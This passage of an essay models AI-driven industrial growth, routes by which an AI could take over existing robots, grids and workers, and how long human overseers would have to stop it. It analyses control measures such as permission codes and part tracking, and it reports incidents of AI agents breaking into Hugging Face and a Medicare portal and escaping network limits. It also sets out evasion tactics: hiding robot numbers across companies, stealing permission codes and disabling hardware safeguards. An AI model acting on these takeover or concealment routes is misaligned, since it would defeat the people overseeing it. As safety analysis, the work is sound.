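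1 / (1 − s).

With an s of 0.02, output rises by 2%. With an s of 0.95, it rises twentyfold.

Binder relies on the second case. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that task, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. By then, AI would probably have learned to do the remaining task. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, agrees that growth accelerates once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, but expects the need to automate so many of them to delay the large gains. The two sides mostly disagree about how soon s will approach 1, which is more a question about AI and robots than about economics.

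Some tasks might remain hard to automate for a long time. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows formally that even with unlimited computing power, human labour remains necessary if some essential physical task is infinitely costly to automate. That condition seems too strong, since the human body already does these tasks with ordinary matter and little energy. The paper adds that if computing power is limited, a very high but finite cost is enough. Such a task could delay growth for years, but probably not permanently.

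*Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes that the last bottleneck is instead people checking the work of machines. If AI did 99% of the work and people had to do the rest, the same formula would cap growth at a hundredfold. This cap would apply to a company that insisted on human checks, but not to an AI that had stopped asking for them.

The two sides also measure different things. Economists usually forecast gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what people buy. As machines make goods cheaper, services that people prefer to get from other people, such as childcare, take up more of that total and slow its growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that factories and machines could still multiply rapidly. Military strength and the ability to build more machines depend on physical output, so robots doubling every year would be a concern even if GDP grew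 slowly.

A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that production of the most advanced computer chips might become the bottleneck, perhaps only after several doublings. Binder answered that chips make up too small a share of the necessary capital, and that a larger chip industry could compensate for long lead times. But he admitted that his tables might hide the problem by grouping chips into a broader industry.

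His answer is convincing for an economy that doubles every year, but much less so for one that doubles every two weeks. An advanced chip takes about 90 days to make. An economy that doubled every 13 days would grow more than a hundredfold in that time. Even if an AI cut the production time to 30 days, as Binder assumes, the economy would grow fivefold before the chips were finished. Robots would need simpler chips that are quicker to make, or the whole system would have to grow more slowly. Doubling times of several months therefore seem much more likely than weeks, at least until someone finds a faster way to make chips.

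Another commenter asked who would buy all the output, since people want only so many cars. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary demand could support at least three doublings. Rival countries might also keep building for military reasons.

Neither answer proves that people would choose to grow this fast. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder, and the person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The criticism is fair if people remain in charge of investment. But an AI that wanted more machines for its own purposes would not need customers, so lack of demand would not hold it back.

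## Ways of acting that these limits barely slow

All of these growth rates describe an actor that has to build its machines before it can use them. If a stock of machines doubles in a time D, growing from N₀ machines to N takes

D log₂(N/N₀).

Suppose a task needs 10 million robots and the number of robots doubles every year. An AI that starts with 10,000 robots needs ten years to reach that number. One that starts with a million needs a little over three, and one that gains control of 10 million existing robots can start immediately. If the AI needs the robots only once, it can also ignore how quickly they wear out. The same reasoning applies to human workers and to energy that somebody else has already stored.

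### Directing human workers

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab for the safety of robots and other "physical AI", point out that today's digital AI acts on the physical world only through people. In their Forethought paper, Davidson and Hadshar expect AI-directed human labour to be the first stage of an industrial explosion, because it requires better thinking but no new machines. Workers would carry phones or other sensors so that an AI could watch and advise them as they worked. The AI would use the same data to improve whole factories, and it could coordinate many people on a complicated project by adjusting the plan as they went.

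Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three factors to get 12, then round down. The last column of the table shows more cautious values.

| Source of the gain | Davidson and Hadshar | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.5 |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | 2 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.4 |
| All three together | about 10 | about 4 |

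The evidence cited for the first factor is the wages of US labourers, which range from $13 to $26 an hour, and studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The wages are weak evidence, because the top of the range is twice the bottom but only 1.3 times the midpoint. The studies are better evidence, but they don't show that advice can turn an average worker into one of the best. The gain from advice also shrinks where a press or an oven sets the pace, because advice speeds up only the worker's share of the job.

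The second factor comes from the finding that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Part of that lead probably comes from having better workers, which the first factor already counts. If the staff of top firms are 1.5 times as productive as average, that leaves a factor of 2 for better organisation. Some of that may instead come from better equipment, which advice from an AI does not supply.

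The third factor applies if AI takes over so much office work that the number of manual workers doubles. With labour at about half of production costs, as before, a standard economic model implies that twice as many workers sharing the same equipment would produce √2, or about 1.4, times the output. Night shifts would bring the gain closer to 2 in workshops that now close in the evening, but not in steelworks and smelters that already run around the clock.

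The cautious values could be too low, since an AI might find better methods than any people use today. But even a fourfold rise would double the world's physical output twice, without any new robots. Davidson and Hadshar think this could happen quite quickly in principle, depending on regulation and how readily people adapt. The gain happens only once, because people can work only so efficiently. It would still speed up the next stage, since a machine that produces four times as much recovers its cost in a quarter of the time.

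If an AI with hostile aims relies on human workers, they can refuse or tell somebody what they are doing. Alt and colleagues make this point about soldiers. A military coup has always needed the support of many soldiers, but a sufficiently automated army could reduce the number of people who must agree from thousands to a few at the top. Civilian workers are a weaker check when each sees only a small, harmless-looking part of a project.

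### Using machines that already exist

Computers already operate power stations, water pumps, warehouses, trains and factory robots. An AI that controlled the software could immediately use these machines at their full capacity, though it could not make them stronger or faster than they were built to be. It could run them, stop them or use them for something their owners never intended.

Independent hardware protection further limits what an AI can do. A fuse melts when the current gets too high, and a relief valve opens at a set pressure, whatever commands the computer sends. These devices can keep a boiler from bursting, but they can't stop a program from switching the boiler off in winter or from misusing many machines while each stays within its own limits.

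Several copies of the same computer are much less independent than they seem. Stein, the control engineer who analysed the X-29, explains that designers often install three identical control channels and follow the majority. Even very good electronic equipment fails about once in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. If each channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that at least two fail in that hour is about 3 in 100 million. But an error in software that all three channels share would disable them together, and so would an intruder who controlled that software. The X-29 therefore carried three simple analogue controllers as backups for its three digital ones. The Airbus A320 airliner uses two makes of processor, with programs that different teams wrote in different languages.

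Protection also fails if someone can reach and disable it. According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), operators at the Soviet nuclear plant could bypass automatic shutdowns by connecting wires to accessible terminals, and the plant's procedures sometimes allowed this. An AI would need something like a robot to connect those wires. Alt and colleagues warn that robots with access to their own hardware might remove their safety mechanisms. If the same AI controlled a factory's machines and its maintenance robots, few devices in the building would be independent of it.

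### How quickly things fail

Building takes time because actuators of limited power have to put energy and materials in place bit by bit. Destruction can be much faster because the energy is already there, and the trigger doesn't have to supply it. A match can burn down a barn full of hay that took all summer to gather. In an unstable system with divergence rate p, a disturbance grows by a factor of N in (ln N)/p seconds.

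On 26 April 1986, the operators of Chernobyl's fourth reactor were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. The reactor was unstable at low power because steam in its cooling channels strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. The IAEA report includes a Soviet commission's chronology of what followed.

The test began at 01:23:04, when the steam supply to the turbine was shut off. For the next 36 seconds, no instrument reading gave the operators a reason to act. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency stop button, for reasons the commission could not establish. Three seconds later, alarms came on for high and rapidly rising power. Six seconds after that, a signal showed rising pressure around the core, which meant that at least one fuel channel had burst.

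The emergency rods needed 18 seconds to move all the way into the core, and they jammed about halfway. As each rod started down, the graphite section beneath it pushed water out of the lower part of the core. That water had been absorbing neutrons, so the rods at first made the reaction there stronger. The commission concluded that pressing the button had set off the accident.

Stein estimated a divergence rate of 1.5 to 2 per second from the final rise in power. At that rate, power doubles in less than half a second and would take 4 to 5 seconds to climb from the starting level of 200 megawatts to the peak he reports, about 300,000 megawatts. That fits within the chronology's nine seconds, although the true peak is uncertain. In one set of calculations cited by the commission, power reached only 31 to 64 times its starting level after 6.5 seconds.

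The IAEA report later corrected the version of events that Stein relied on in 1989. He believed that an automatic shutdown would have saved the plant if the operators had not disabled it. The IAEA's experts had said the same of one of the disabled circuits, but withdrew the claim once they understood that the emergency rods could cause a surge. Stein's main criticism still stands. The designers relied on written rules to keep operators away from dangerous conditions, when they could have built hardware to enforce those rules.

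The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 took only seconds longer. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. Many generators hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in a grid without doing useful work. When the voltage rose too high, protective devices disconnected some of these generators. The voltage then rose further, and more generators disconnected.

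The first large loss, of 355 megawatts, came at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts followed at 12:33:16, and 928 more a second later. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. The whole system collapsed at 12:33:24, according to ENTSO-E's preliminary timeline (2025). The three losses add up to about 2,000 megawatts. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the unserved demand at about 31,500 megawatts, nearly sixteen times as much.

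The automatic defences worked as designed but did not help. They disconnect customers to balance a shortage of generation, which does not lower a high voltage. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, acknowledged that its defence system could not isolate an incident of this kind. Spain also had large coils, called shunt reactors, that lower the voltage, but only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff had to switch on the rest by hand and did not have time to do so.

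| | Chernobyl, 1986 | Spain and Portugal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First signs of trouble before the failure | 56 minutes | About 2 hours |
| Start of the failure to collapse | 9 seconds | 27 seconds |
| Time to restore | Never restored | 12 hours in Portugal, 15½ in Spain |

The times in the first row start when Chernobyl's power unexpectedly fell almost to zero and when the first significant voltage swings began in Spain. In both cases, a dangerous condition developed slowly before a fast failure. The Soviet commission thought that during the last 53 minutes, using Chernobyl's emergency stop would probably have damaged the core, although nobody in the control room knew this.

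Restoring Spain's grid took about 2,000 times as long as losing it. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* reports that building the first two reactors at Chernobyl took from 1970 to 1977, about 25 million times as long as the nine seconds. Spain recovered within a day probably because the protective devices that brought down the grid also saved the generators from damage.

Both events were accidents. ENTSO-E's chair said that nothing in the findings on the blackout pointed to a cyberattack, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*. The two events are good evidence of how fast a system can fail once its safety margin is gone, but we can learn little from them about how easily an AI could bring a healthy system to that point.

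### Whether a takeover would need new industry

Critics of AI takeover scenarios argue that physical power takes years to build and that people would notice the buildup. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. New weapons need special materials, precision manufacturing and repeated tests. An AI could speed up some of this work but would struggle to hide it.

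RAND researcher Michael Vermeer makes a related argument in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team looked for ways an AI could cause human extinction and found that it would be very hard, though not impossible. Even the world's 12,000 or so existing nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. He concludes that an AI would need to aim for extinction, control the key physical systems, have human helpers who hid its actions for long enough, and be able to carry on without people.

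The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI would not need to act quickly, because once people had permanently lost control, it would have billions of years to do whatever it wanted. On this view, gaining control is the step that matters, and it might require only existing people, institutions and machines. Davidson and Hadshar take a position between the two. They think many routes to a takeover depend on new infrastructure, so they expect faster industrial growth to bring the danger closer.

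Slow construction protects people only if an AI cannot win with what already exists, and if people recognise its preparations as a threat while they can still stop them. The second condition is more doubtful. A new robot factory is easy to see, but it looks the same whether it serves its customers or an AI's private plans. People will probably welcome the factory if the economy is growing rapidly.

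Those who think no new industry is needed must also assume that the AI can gain control of enough existing systems, or enough people, despite independent protection and the risk of exposure. Its action must do lasting harm to people's ability to respond, which the Iberian blackout did not do. The AI must also keep its own electricity, chips and repairs going afterwards. An AI that brought down the power grid might soon shut itself down too, unless it had its own power supply.

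The third condition makes sudden destruction a poor route to lasting control. An AI that depended on human workers would do better to keep the economy running and gain influence over the people in charge of it. It would need no new machines, but many people would have to cooperate with it, or at least not know its aims. An AI that meant to do without people would need enough robots to maintain power stations, mines and chip factories, and the growth rates calculated earlier would fully apply to it.

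Those growth rates protect people only until the robots are built, and companies are already building them for commercial reasons. If the world eventually has hundreds of millions of capable robots, an AI that gained control of them would skip the years of construction that the critics rely on.

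## How much time people would have to intervene

If an AI has to build its own machines, people may be able to stop it before it has enough of them. Whether they can depends partly on the oversight delay, which is the total time people need to detect a development, decide what to do and have their response take effect. It also depends on how much the AI's stock of machines grows during that delay.

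### Overseers as a slow controller

In control theory terms, the overseers are a controller with a long delay, and the growing stock of machines is the unstable system they are trying to control. The model below is an illustration, not a forecast, because real overseers have more options than it includes and a real AI might resist.

If the stock grows at a rate λ, then during an oversight delay τ it grows by a factor of

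e^(λτ).

During a 90-day delay, a stock of machines grows by a factor of 1.2 if it doubles every year and about 20 if it doubles every three weeks. Davidson and Hadshar estimated that a robot workforce would take about a year to double for the first time, while Binder calculated that a redesigned energy system might double within weeks. The 2/p limit on how late a controller can react does not apply, because overseers only need to stop the growth, not balance the stock at a fixed size. But if they wait too long, there may be more machines than they can handle.

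Suppose people can disable at most U machines a day. A stock of N machines then changes at a rate of

dN/dt = λN − U.

If people can disable U machines per day and the AI's stock of machines grows at a continuous rate of λ per day, the stock shrinks only if it is smaller than U/λ. Above that threshold, the AI adds machines faster than people can disable them. If people can disable 1,000 machines per day, the threshold is about 527,000 machines when the stock doubles every year and about 30,000 when it doubles every three weeks.

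An unstable aircraft has a similar point of no return, beyond which its control surfaces are too weak to bring it back. In both cases delay makes matters worse. The largest stock that people can still eliminate, counted on the day the oversight delay begins, is

(U/λ) e^(−λτ).

With a 90-day delay, that is 444,000 machines at yearly doubling but only about 1,550 at three-week doubling.

A stock of machines below the threshold can still take a long time to eliminate. If it is half the threshold, eliminating it takes one doubling time. With a doubling time of one year, people who start with 263,000 machines to disable would need a year and would have to disable 365,000, because the AI would build another 102,000 while they worked.

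The model also gives the time people would have to intervene. Suppose the oversight delay begins when the AI has 10,000 machines, because a smaller operation would look like any other robot company. The table shows how long the stock then takes to reach the threshold, with U still at 1,000 a day.

| Doubling time | Threshold | Time to reach it from 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 527,000 | 5.7 years |
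| 6 months | 263,000 | 2.4 years |
| 3 months | 132,000 | 11 months |
| 3 weeks | 30,000 | 34 days |

Making growth 17 times as fast shortens the available time by a factor of 62, because the stock grows faster and also has less far to go. A 90-day oversight delay fits easily within the available time in the first three rows, but in the last row it would make people act almost two months too late.

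### What the model leaves out

People would seldom have to disable robots one at a time. If 5,000 robots charge at one site, cutting off its power stops all of them once their batteries run down. A team that can shut down five such sites a day disables 25,000 robots a day, which raises the threshold to 13 million robots if their number doubles every year, or about 760,000 if it doubles every three weeks. This works less well against an operation that has its own solar panels spread over a wide area, because people then have to reach the panels too.

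Cutting off supplies stops an AI's stock of machines from growing, without removing any machines. A fast-growing operation is more vulnerable to this because it uses up its reserves sooner. Suppose an AI has enough computer chips to last 90 days at its current rate of use, and that its use rises as its stock of machines grows. The chips would last 83 days if the stock doubled every year, but only 42 days if it doubled every three weeks. The stock would still grow fourfold in those 42 days.

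Growth also slows when land, metals or energy become scarce, but probably too late to help. An operation with 30,000 robots is tiny compared with the world economy, so it could pass the threshold long before it ran short of resources.

An AI could leave people less time to intervene by hiding how many robots it had, for example by dividing them among many companies so that none attracted attention. If the number of robots doubled every year and the oversight delay began at 100,000 robots instead of 10,000, people would have 2.4 years left after the delay instead of 5.7. If the number doubled every three weeks, it would already be more than three times the threshold by the end of a delay that began at 100,000.

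People could respond with machines of their own, so that U grows too. If U stays proportional to the AI's stock, people win whenever they can disable a larger share of that stock each day than the AI adds. The AI adds 0.19% a day if its stock doubles every year, and 3.3% a day if it doubles every three weeks. But people would then depend on other AI systems to run their machines, and those systems would have to be trustworthy.

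### How long real delays have been

Several incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show how long people take to notice and stop an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. They all involved software rather than robots, so they are better evidence of how quickly people detect a problem and decide what to do than of how long it would take to shut down a factory.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. On 20 July, 12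 days after the main part of the attack began, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI then set itself much shorter targets. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company says it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

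*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first question got through, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Detection was well within the target, but more than 90% of the total delay came after the alert.

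In November, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the system works. Each time a job requests more output from the model, the computers that run the model check whether the job still has permission. They store recent permissions to save time, so a cancelled job can keep running on an old one for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate. If someone had used such a system as soon as the September alert was acknowledged, the agent would have been online for about 16 minutes instead of 2.7 hours.

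The 35 seconds cover only the last part of the oversight delay, and only for copies of the model running on OpenAI's own computers. A robot may also keep moving after the model's output is halted, if a simpler on-board program can run without the model. A drone's on-board controller has to keep working until the drone has landed, so its emergency stop takes as long as the landing.

Delays grow much longer when information has to pass between organisations. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

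| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it | up to 54 |
| From the record until OpenAI emailed the agency | at least 29 |
| From the email until the agency saw it | 1.5 |
| From then until the agency confirmed the weakness | 4 |
| From the confirmation until the prime minister's office heard | about 4 |

The whole chain took 92 days. OpenAI found the breach only because it reviewed billions of earlier agent runs. Its email went to a public tip inbox that staff checked once a day. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the prime minister called the direct effects minor. That probably made everyone less hurried than in a clear emergency.

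The next table shows how much a stock of machines would grow during each of these delays.

| Delay | Growth at yearly doubling | Growth at three-week doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds (halting a model's output) | almost none | 0.001% |
| 2.7 hours (September incident) | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| 12 days (Hugging Face) | 2.3% | 49% |
| 92 days (Medicare) | 19% | 21-fold |

A faster emergency stop would therefore hardly help against industrial growth. Detecting a problem sooner and telling the right people would help far more. In September, OpenAI began using a new process for reporting safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). The Australian government plans to create a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on AI companies that do not notify the government rapidly, according to *Australia plans AI crackdown after OpenAI's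 Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

Even these figures may be too low for a serious attempt at concealment. They come from incidents that somebody discovered, and none of the reports describes an agent that tried for months to stay hidden. Political decisions can also take longer than any step in the table. The breach happened in June 2026, the government announced its plans in November, and it intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. In that time, a stock that doubled every year would grow by perhaps half, while one that doubled every three weeks would grow more than 300-fold in the first six months.

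### How other industries allow for slow people

Engineers in dangerous industries first work out how much time the physical process allows, then design a response that fits within that time. They rarely assume that people will react quickly.

In chemical plants, process safety time is the time between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety system does nothing. This standard definition comes from *Process Safety Time* by EEMUA, an association of companies that own industrial equipment. For example, if a valve sticks open and the liquid in a tank starts to rise by 2 centimetres a minute from 40 centimetres below the rim, the process safety time is 20 minutes.

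Because such estimates are uncertain, Instrumentation Tools' *Interlock System Response Time*, a forum answer, recommends that the safety system finish its work in half the available time, which is 10 minutes for the tank. A sensor that trips after 5 minutes and a backup valve that closes in one more would meet that limit. An operator who hears the same alarm, finds the cause and closes the valve by hand would take another 8 minutes. That would prevent the spill but miss the limit, so the plant needs the automatic valve.

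Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* shows that the rule for keeping robots a safe distance from people uses the same method. For the growing stock of machines, the process safety time is how long the stock takes to reach the threshold. Half of that time is the permissible oversight delay, which is about 2.9 years if the stock doubles every year and 17 days if it doubles every three weeks. The 92-day Medicare delay would be acceptable in the first case but about five times the limit in the second.

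Safety systems also get slower with age. Dearden, in *Specifying SIF Response Time* (SIF stands for "safety instrumented function", an automatic safety action), warns that deposits can build up on valves and on the tubes that protect temperature sensors. Designers therefore have to allow for a slower response over the system's working life. Overseers of an AI-run industry would also have to allow for the industry itself, which would probably speed up. If the doubling time fell from a year to six months, the time available in the earlier table would fall from 5.7 years to 2.4, and a response plan that once seemed to leave ample time might be too slow.

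Under a common design rule, a nuclear reactor's automatic systems must handle the first 30 minutes of an accident without help, so that operators have time to work out what has happened before they act. Westinghouse's newer AP1000 reactor is designed to stay cool for 72 hours without operators or outside electricity, partly with water that flows down by gravity from a tank on top of the building. The operators at Chernobyl had only seconds to respond. Engineers later fixed this by changing the reactor's design, since no training could have made the operators react fast enough.

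Arms control is a closer analogy for an AI that might hide what it is doing. A country that secretly takes plutonium or uranium from a civilian plant still has to turn it into bomb parts, and this conversion time gives inspectors a chance to notice. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA's detection time should roughly match the conversion time. The agency is deliberately pessimistic and assumes that the country has already built and tested everything else it needs. Overseers of AI could likewise assume that a hostile AI has finished all its designs and software, so that only the physical work remains.

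The IAEA has traditionally aimed to detect the loss of enough separated plutonium for one bomb within a month. The goal is three months for plutonium in spent fuel, which is harder to extract, and a year for low-enriched uranium. But the agency estimates that a country could shape plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, so a monthly inspection might come too late. Even if detection were as fast as this conversion, other countries would have no time to decide on a response and carry it out. The goals work mainly by deterrence, because a country that expects to be caught may not try. An AI that cared only about winning would have less to fear from being detected too late to be stopped.

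A related measure, breakout time, is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb after deciding to do so. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and gave up most of its enriched uranium. US officials estimated that this raised its breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran installed better centrifuges and enriched more uranium, and by 2024 US officials estimated its breakout time at one or two weeks. These physical limits gave other countries more time to respond while they lasted, but Iran could reverse them within a few years.

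People in these industries can calculate how fast a tank fills or how much uranium a centrifuge enriches, but nobody can yet calculate what a new AI model will be able to do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety arguments like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but describes them as an aspiration. OpenAI says such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Physical growth is easier to predict than intelligence, which is a reason to base the time limits on factories and power supplies where possible.

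### Slowing machines on purpose

People could also gain time by building limits into the machines, the simplest being a cap on a robot's speed. A manufacturer can choose a gear ratio that prevents the robot from going faster than 1 metre per second, whatever its software commands. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second could then stay ahead of it indefinitely. Honor's robot Lightning, running at its half-marathon pace, would close a 50-metre gap on the same person in about 9 seconds.

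A cap on robots' speed gives people more time in a confrontation with a robot, but it would barely delay an industrial expansion like that of Binder's energy system. The cap can also slow work that depends on how fast robots move, and an AI that designed its own robots would leave it out.

Limiting how many machines may build other machines would add much more time. If only a quarter of the robots that could make robots were allowed to, the stock would take four times as long to double. For a stock that would otherwise double every three weeks, this would extend the time to reach the threshold from 34 days to about ten months. Inspectors would have to check where the robots worked, since those allowed to build robots would look the same as the others.

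A fixed supply of an essential part would have an even stronger effect, because it would make growth linear instead of exponential. The current supply of precision reducers, the scarce gearboxes in robot joints, would limit production to about 1,370 humanoids a day. While that limit held, people who could disable more than that number each day could shrink a fleet of any size. An AI could get around the limit by building its own reducer factory. Chips would be a better part to control, because they are much harder to make.

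### Switches that work by default

Most emergency stops require somebody to act. It is safer for machines to stop unless somebody keeps giving them permission to run. OpenAI's Control Room works this way, blocking all model output if the system fails or someone tampers with it. A robot could have a separate circuit that cuts power to the motors every 24 hours unless a human-run organisation sends a new code. People could then stop a million robots within a day by not sending new codes, so the number they can disable in a day would no longer matter.

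A shorter permission stops machines sooner but makes ordinary network failures more disruptive. With 24-hour permissions, most failures would end before any robot stopped. The organisation that issued the codes would also be an attractive target, because anyone who blocked the codes could shut down hospitals, warehouses and power stations that relied on robots. An AI that stole the means of producing the codes could keep its robots running.

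Chemical plants use several layers of protection so that they don't depend on any single safeguard. *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511*, a presentation on the industry's safety standard, includes a diagram that starts with the design of the process, followed by alarms and operators, automatic shutdowns and mechanical protection, systems that limit the damage, and emergency plans for the plant and the surrounding community. If three layers each stop 90% of failures, and they fail independently, only one failure in a thousand gets through all of them. An intelligent opponent makes independence much harder to achieve, since it can look for a weakness that the layers share or disable them one by one. The layers would hold up best if defeating each one required different skills and different people. Examples include a coded circuit in the robot, a manual switch at the power station and a supplier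 who can refuse to ship parts.

False alarms would do some harm, but often not much. Stopping a factory for two hours every month would reduce its output by about 0.3%. The harm would be greater in industries that cannot pause safely. In an aluminium smelter, for example, the molten metal solidifies after several hours without power and can ruin the equipment. These plants would need stops that reduced the power gradually or cut off raw materials first.

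### Watching factories and power

Large factories are hard to hide. They take months to build, so satellites could see the construction, and local officials would know about it.

Smaller operations are harder to recognise from their electricity use. If each robot uses 500 watts on average, 30,000 robots draw 15 megawatts. Building 1,000 new ones a day would add about 116 megawatts if each takes 10 billion joules to make. The total of 131 megawatts could easily be mistaken for the demand of an ordinary data centre. Electricity use would therefore give good warning of a large, slow-growing stock of robots, but a fast-growing stock could pass the threshold while its consumption still looked unremarkable.

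Inspectors could get earlier warning by tracking parts, much as the IAEA tracks uranium. A humanoid needs at most about 40 precision reducers, so an order for 40,000 of them would reveal a plan to build at least 1,000 robots before any existed. Starting the response at 1,000 robots instead of 10,000 adds 3.3 doublings to the time available. If the number of robots doubles every three weeks, the time available rises from 34 days to 103, just longer than the 92 days of the Medicare case. Slowing the doubling to every six weeks, with the response still starting at 10,000 robots, would have almost the same effect, raising the time to 109 days.

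An order for 1,000 robots could also come from a company with a legitimate use for them, so inspectors would need to visit the factory, find out who controlled it and check that the robots went where the company said. They would also need the authority to stop deliveries while they investigated. Otherwise, the tracking would help people detect a problem sooner, but they would take just as long to decide what to do about it.

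### Who pays for going slower

Safeguards are easier to keep when rivals have them too. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, though the share varies widely between tasks. If oversight placed a similar burden on a robot industry and slowed its growth by a sixth, the number of robots would double every 14.4 months instead of every 12. After five years, a rival without oversight would have 1.8 times as many robots. Under the stricter rule that let only a quarter of robots build others, an unrestricted rival would have eight times as many after four years.

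In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. It reported "great cost and delays" from the new security measures. After the September incident, it paused all training and testing of its most capable models. Anthropic, its closest rival, had argued in the days before the August announcement that it did not need to slow down as long as its own safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Companies are evidently willing to stop for weeks after a frightening incident, but this is weak evidence that they would accept a permanent limit on growth while a competitor did not.

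OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It proposes that developers should have to show that their safeguards work before they build AI beyond agreed levels of ability. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also asks for government measures that "shift incentives" and make it easier to monitor and coordinate development. OpenAI has a commercial interest in rules that bind its rivals, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives. Rival countries would face the same problem with robots, especially if they saw a larger industry as a military advantage.

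Shared limits would also take time to negotiate. If an agreement took two years, a stock of machines that doubled every year would quadruple before it came into force. One that doubled every three weeks would double almost 35 times, far more than the Earth's resources allow. Governments would therefore have to agree on the limits while growth was still slow, when the danger would be less obvious and restraint harder to justify.
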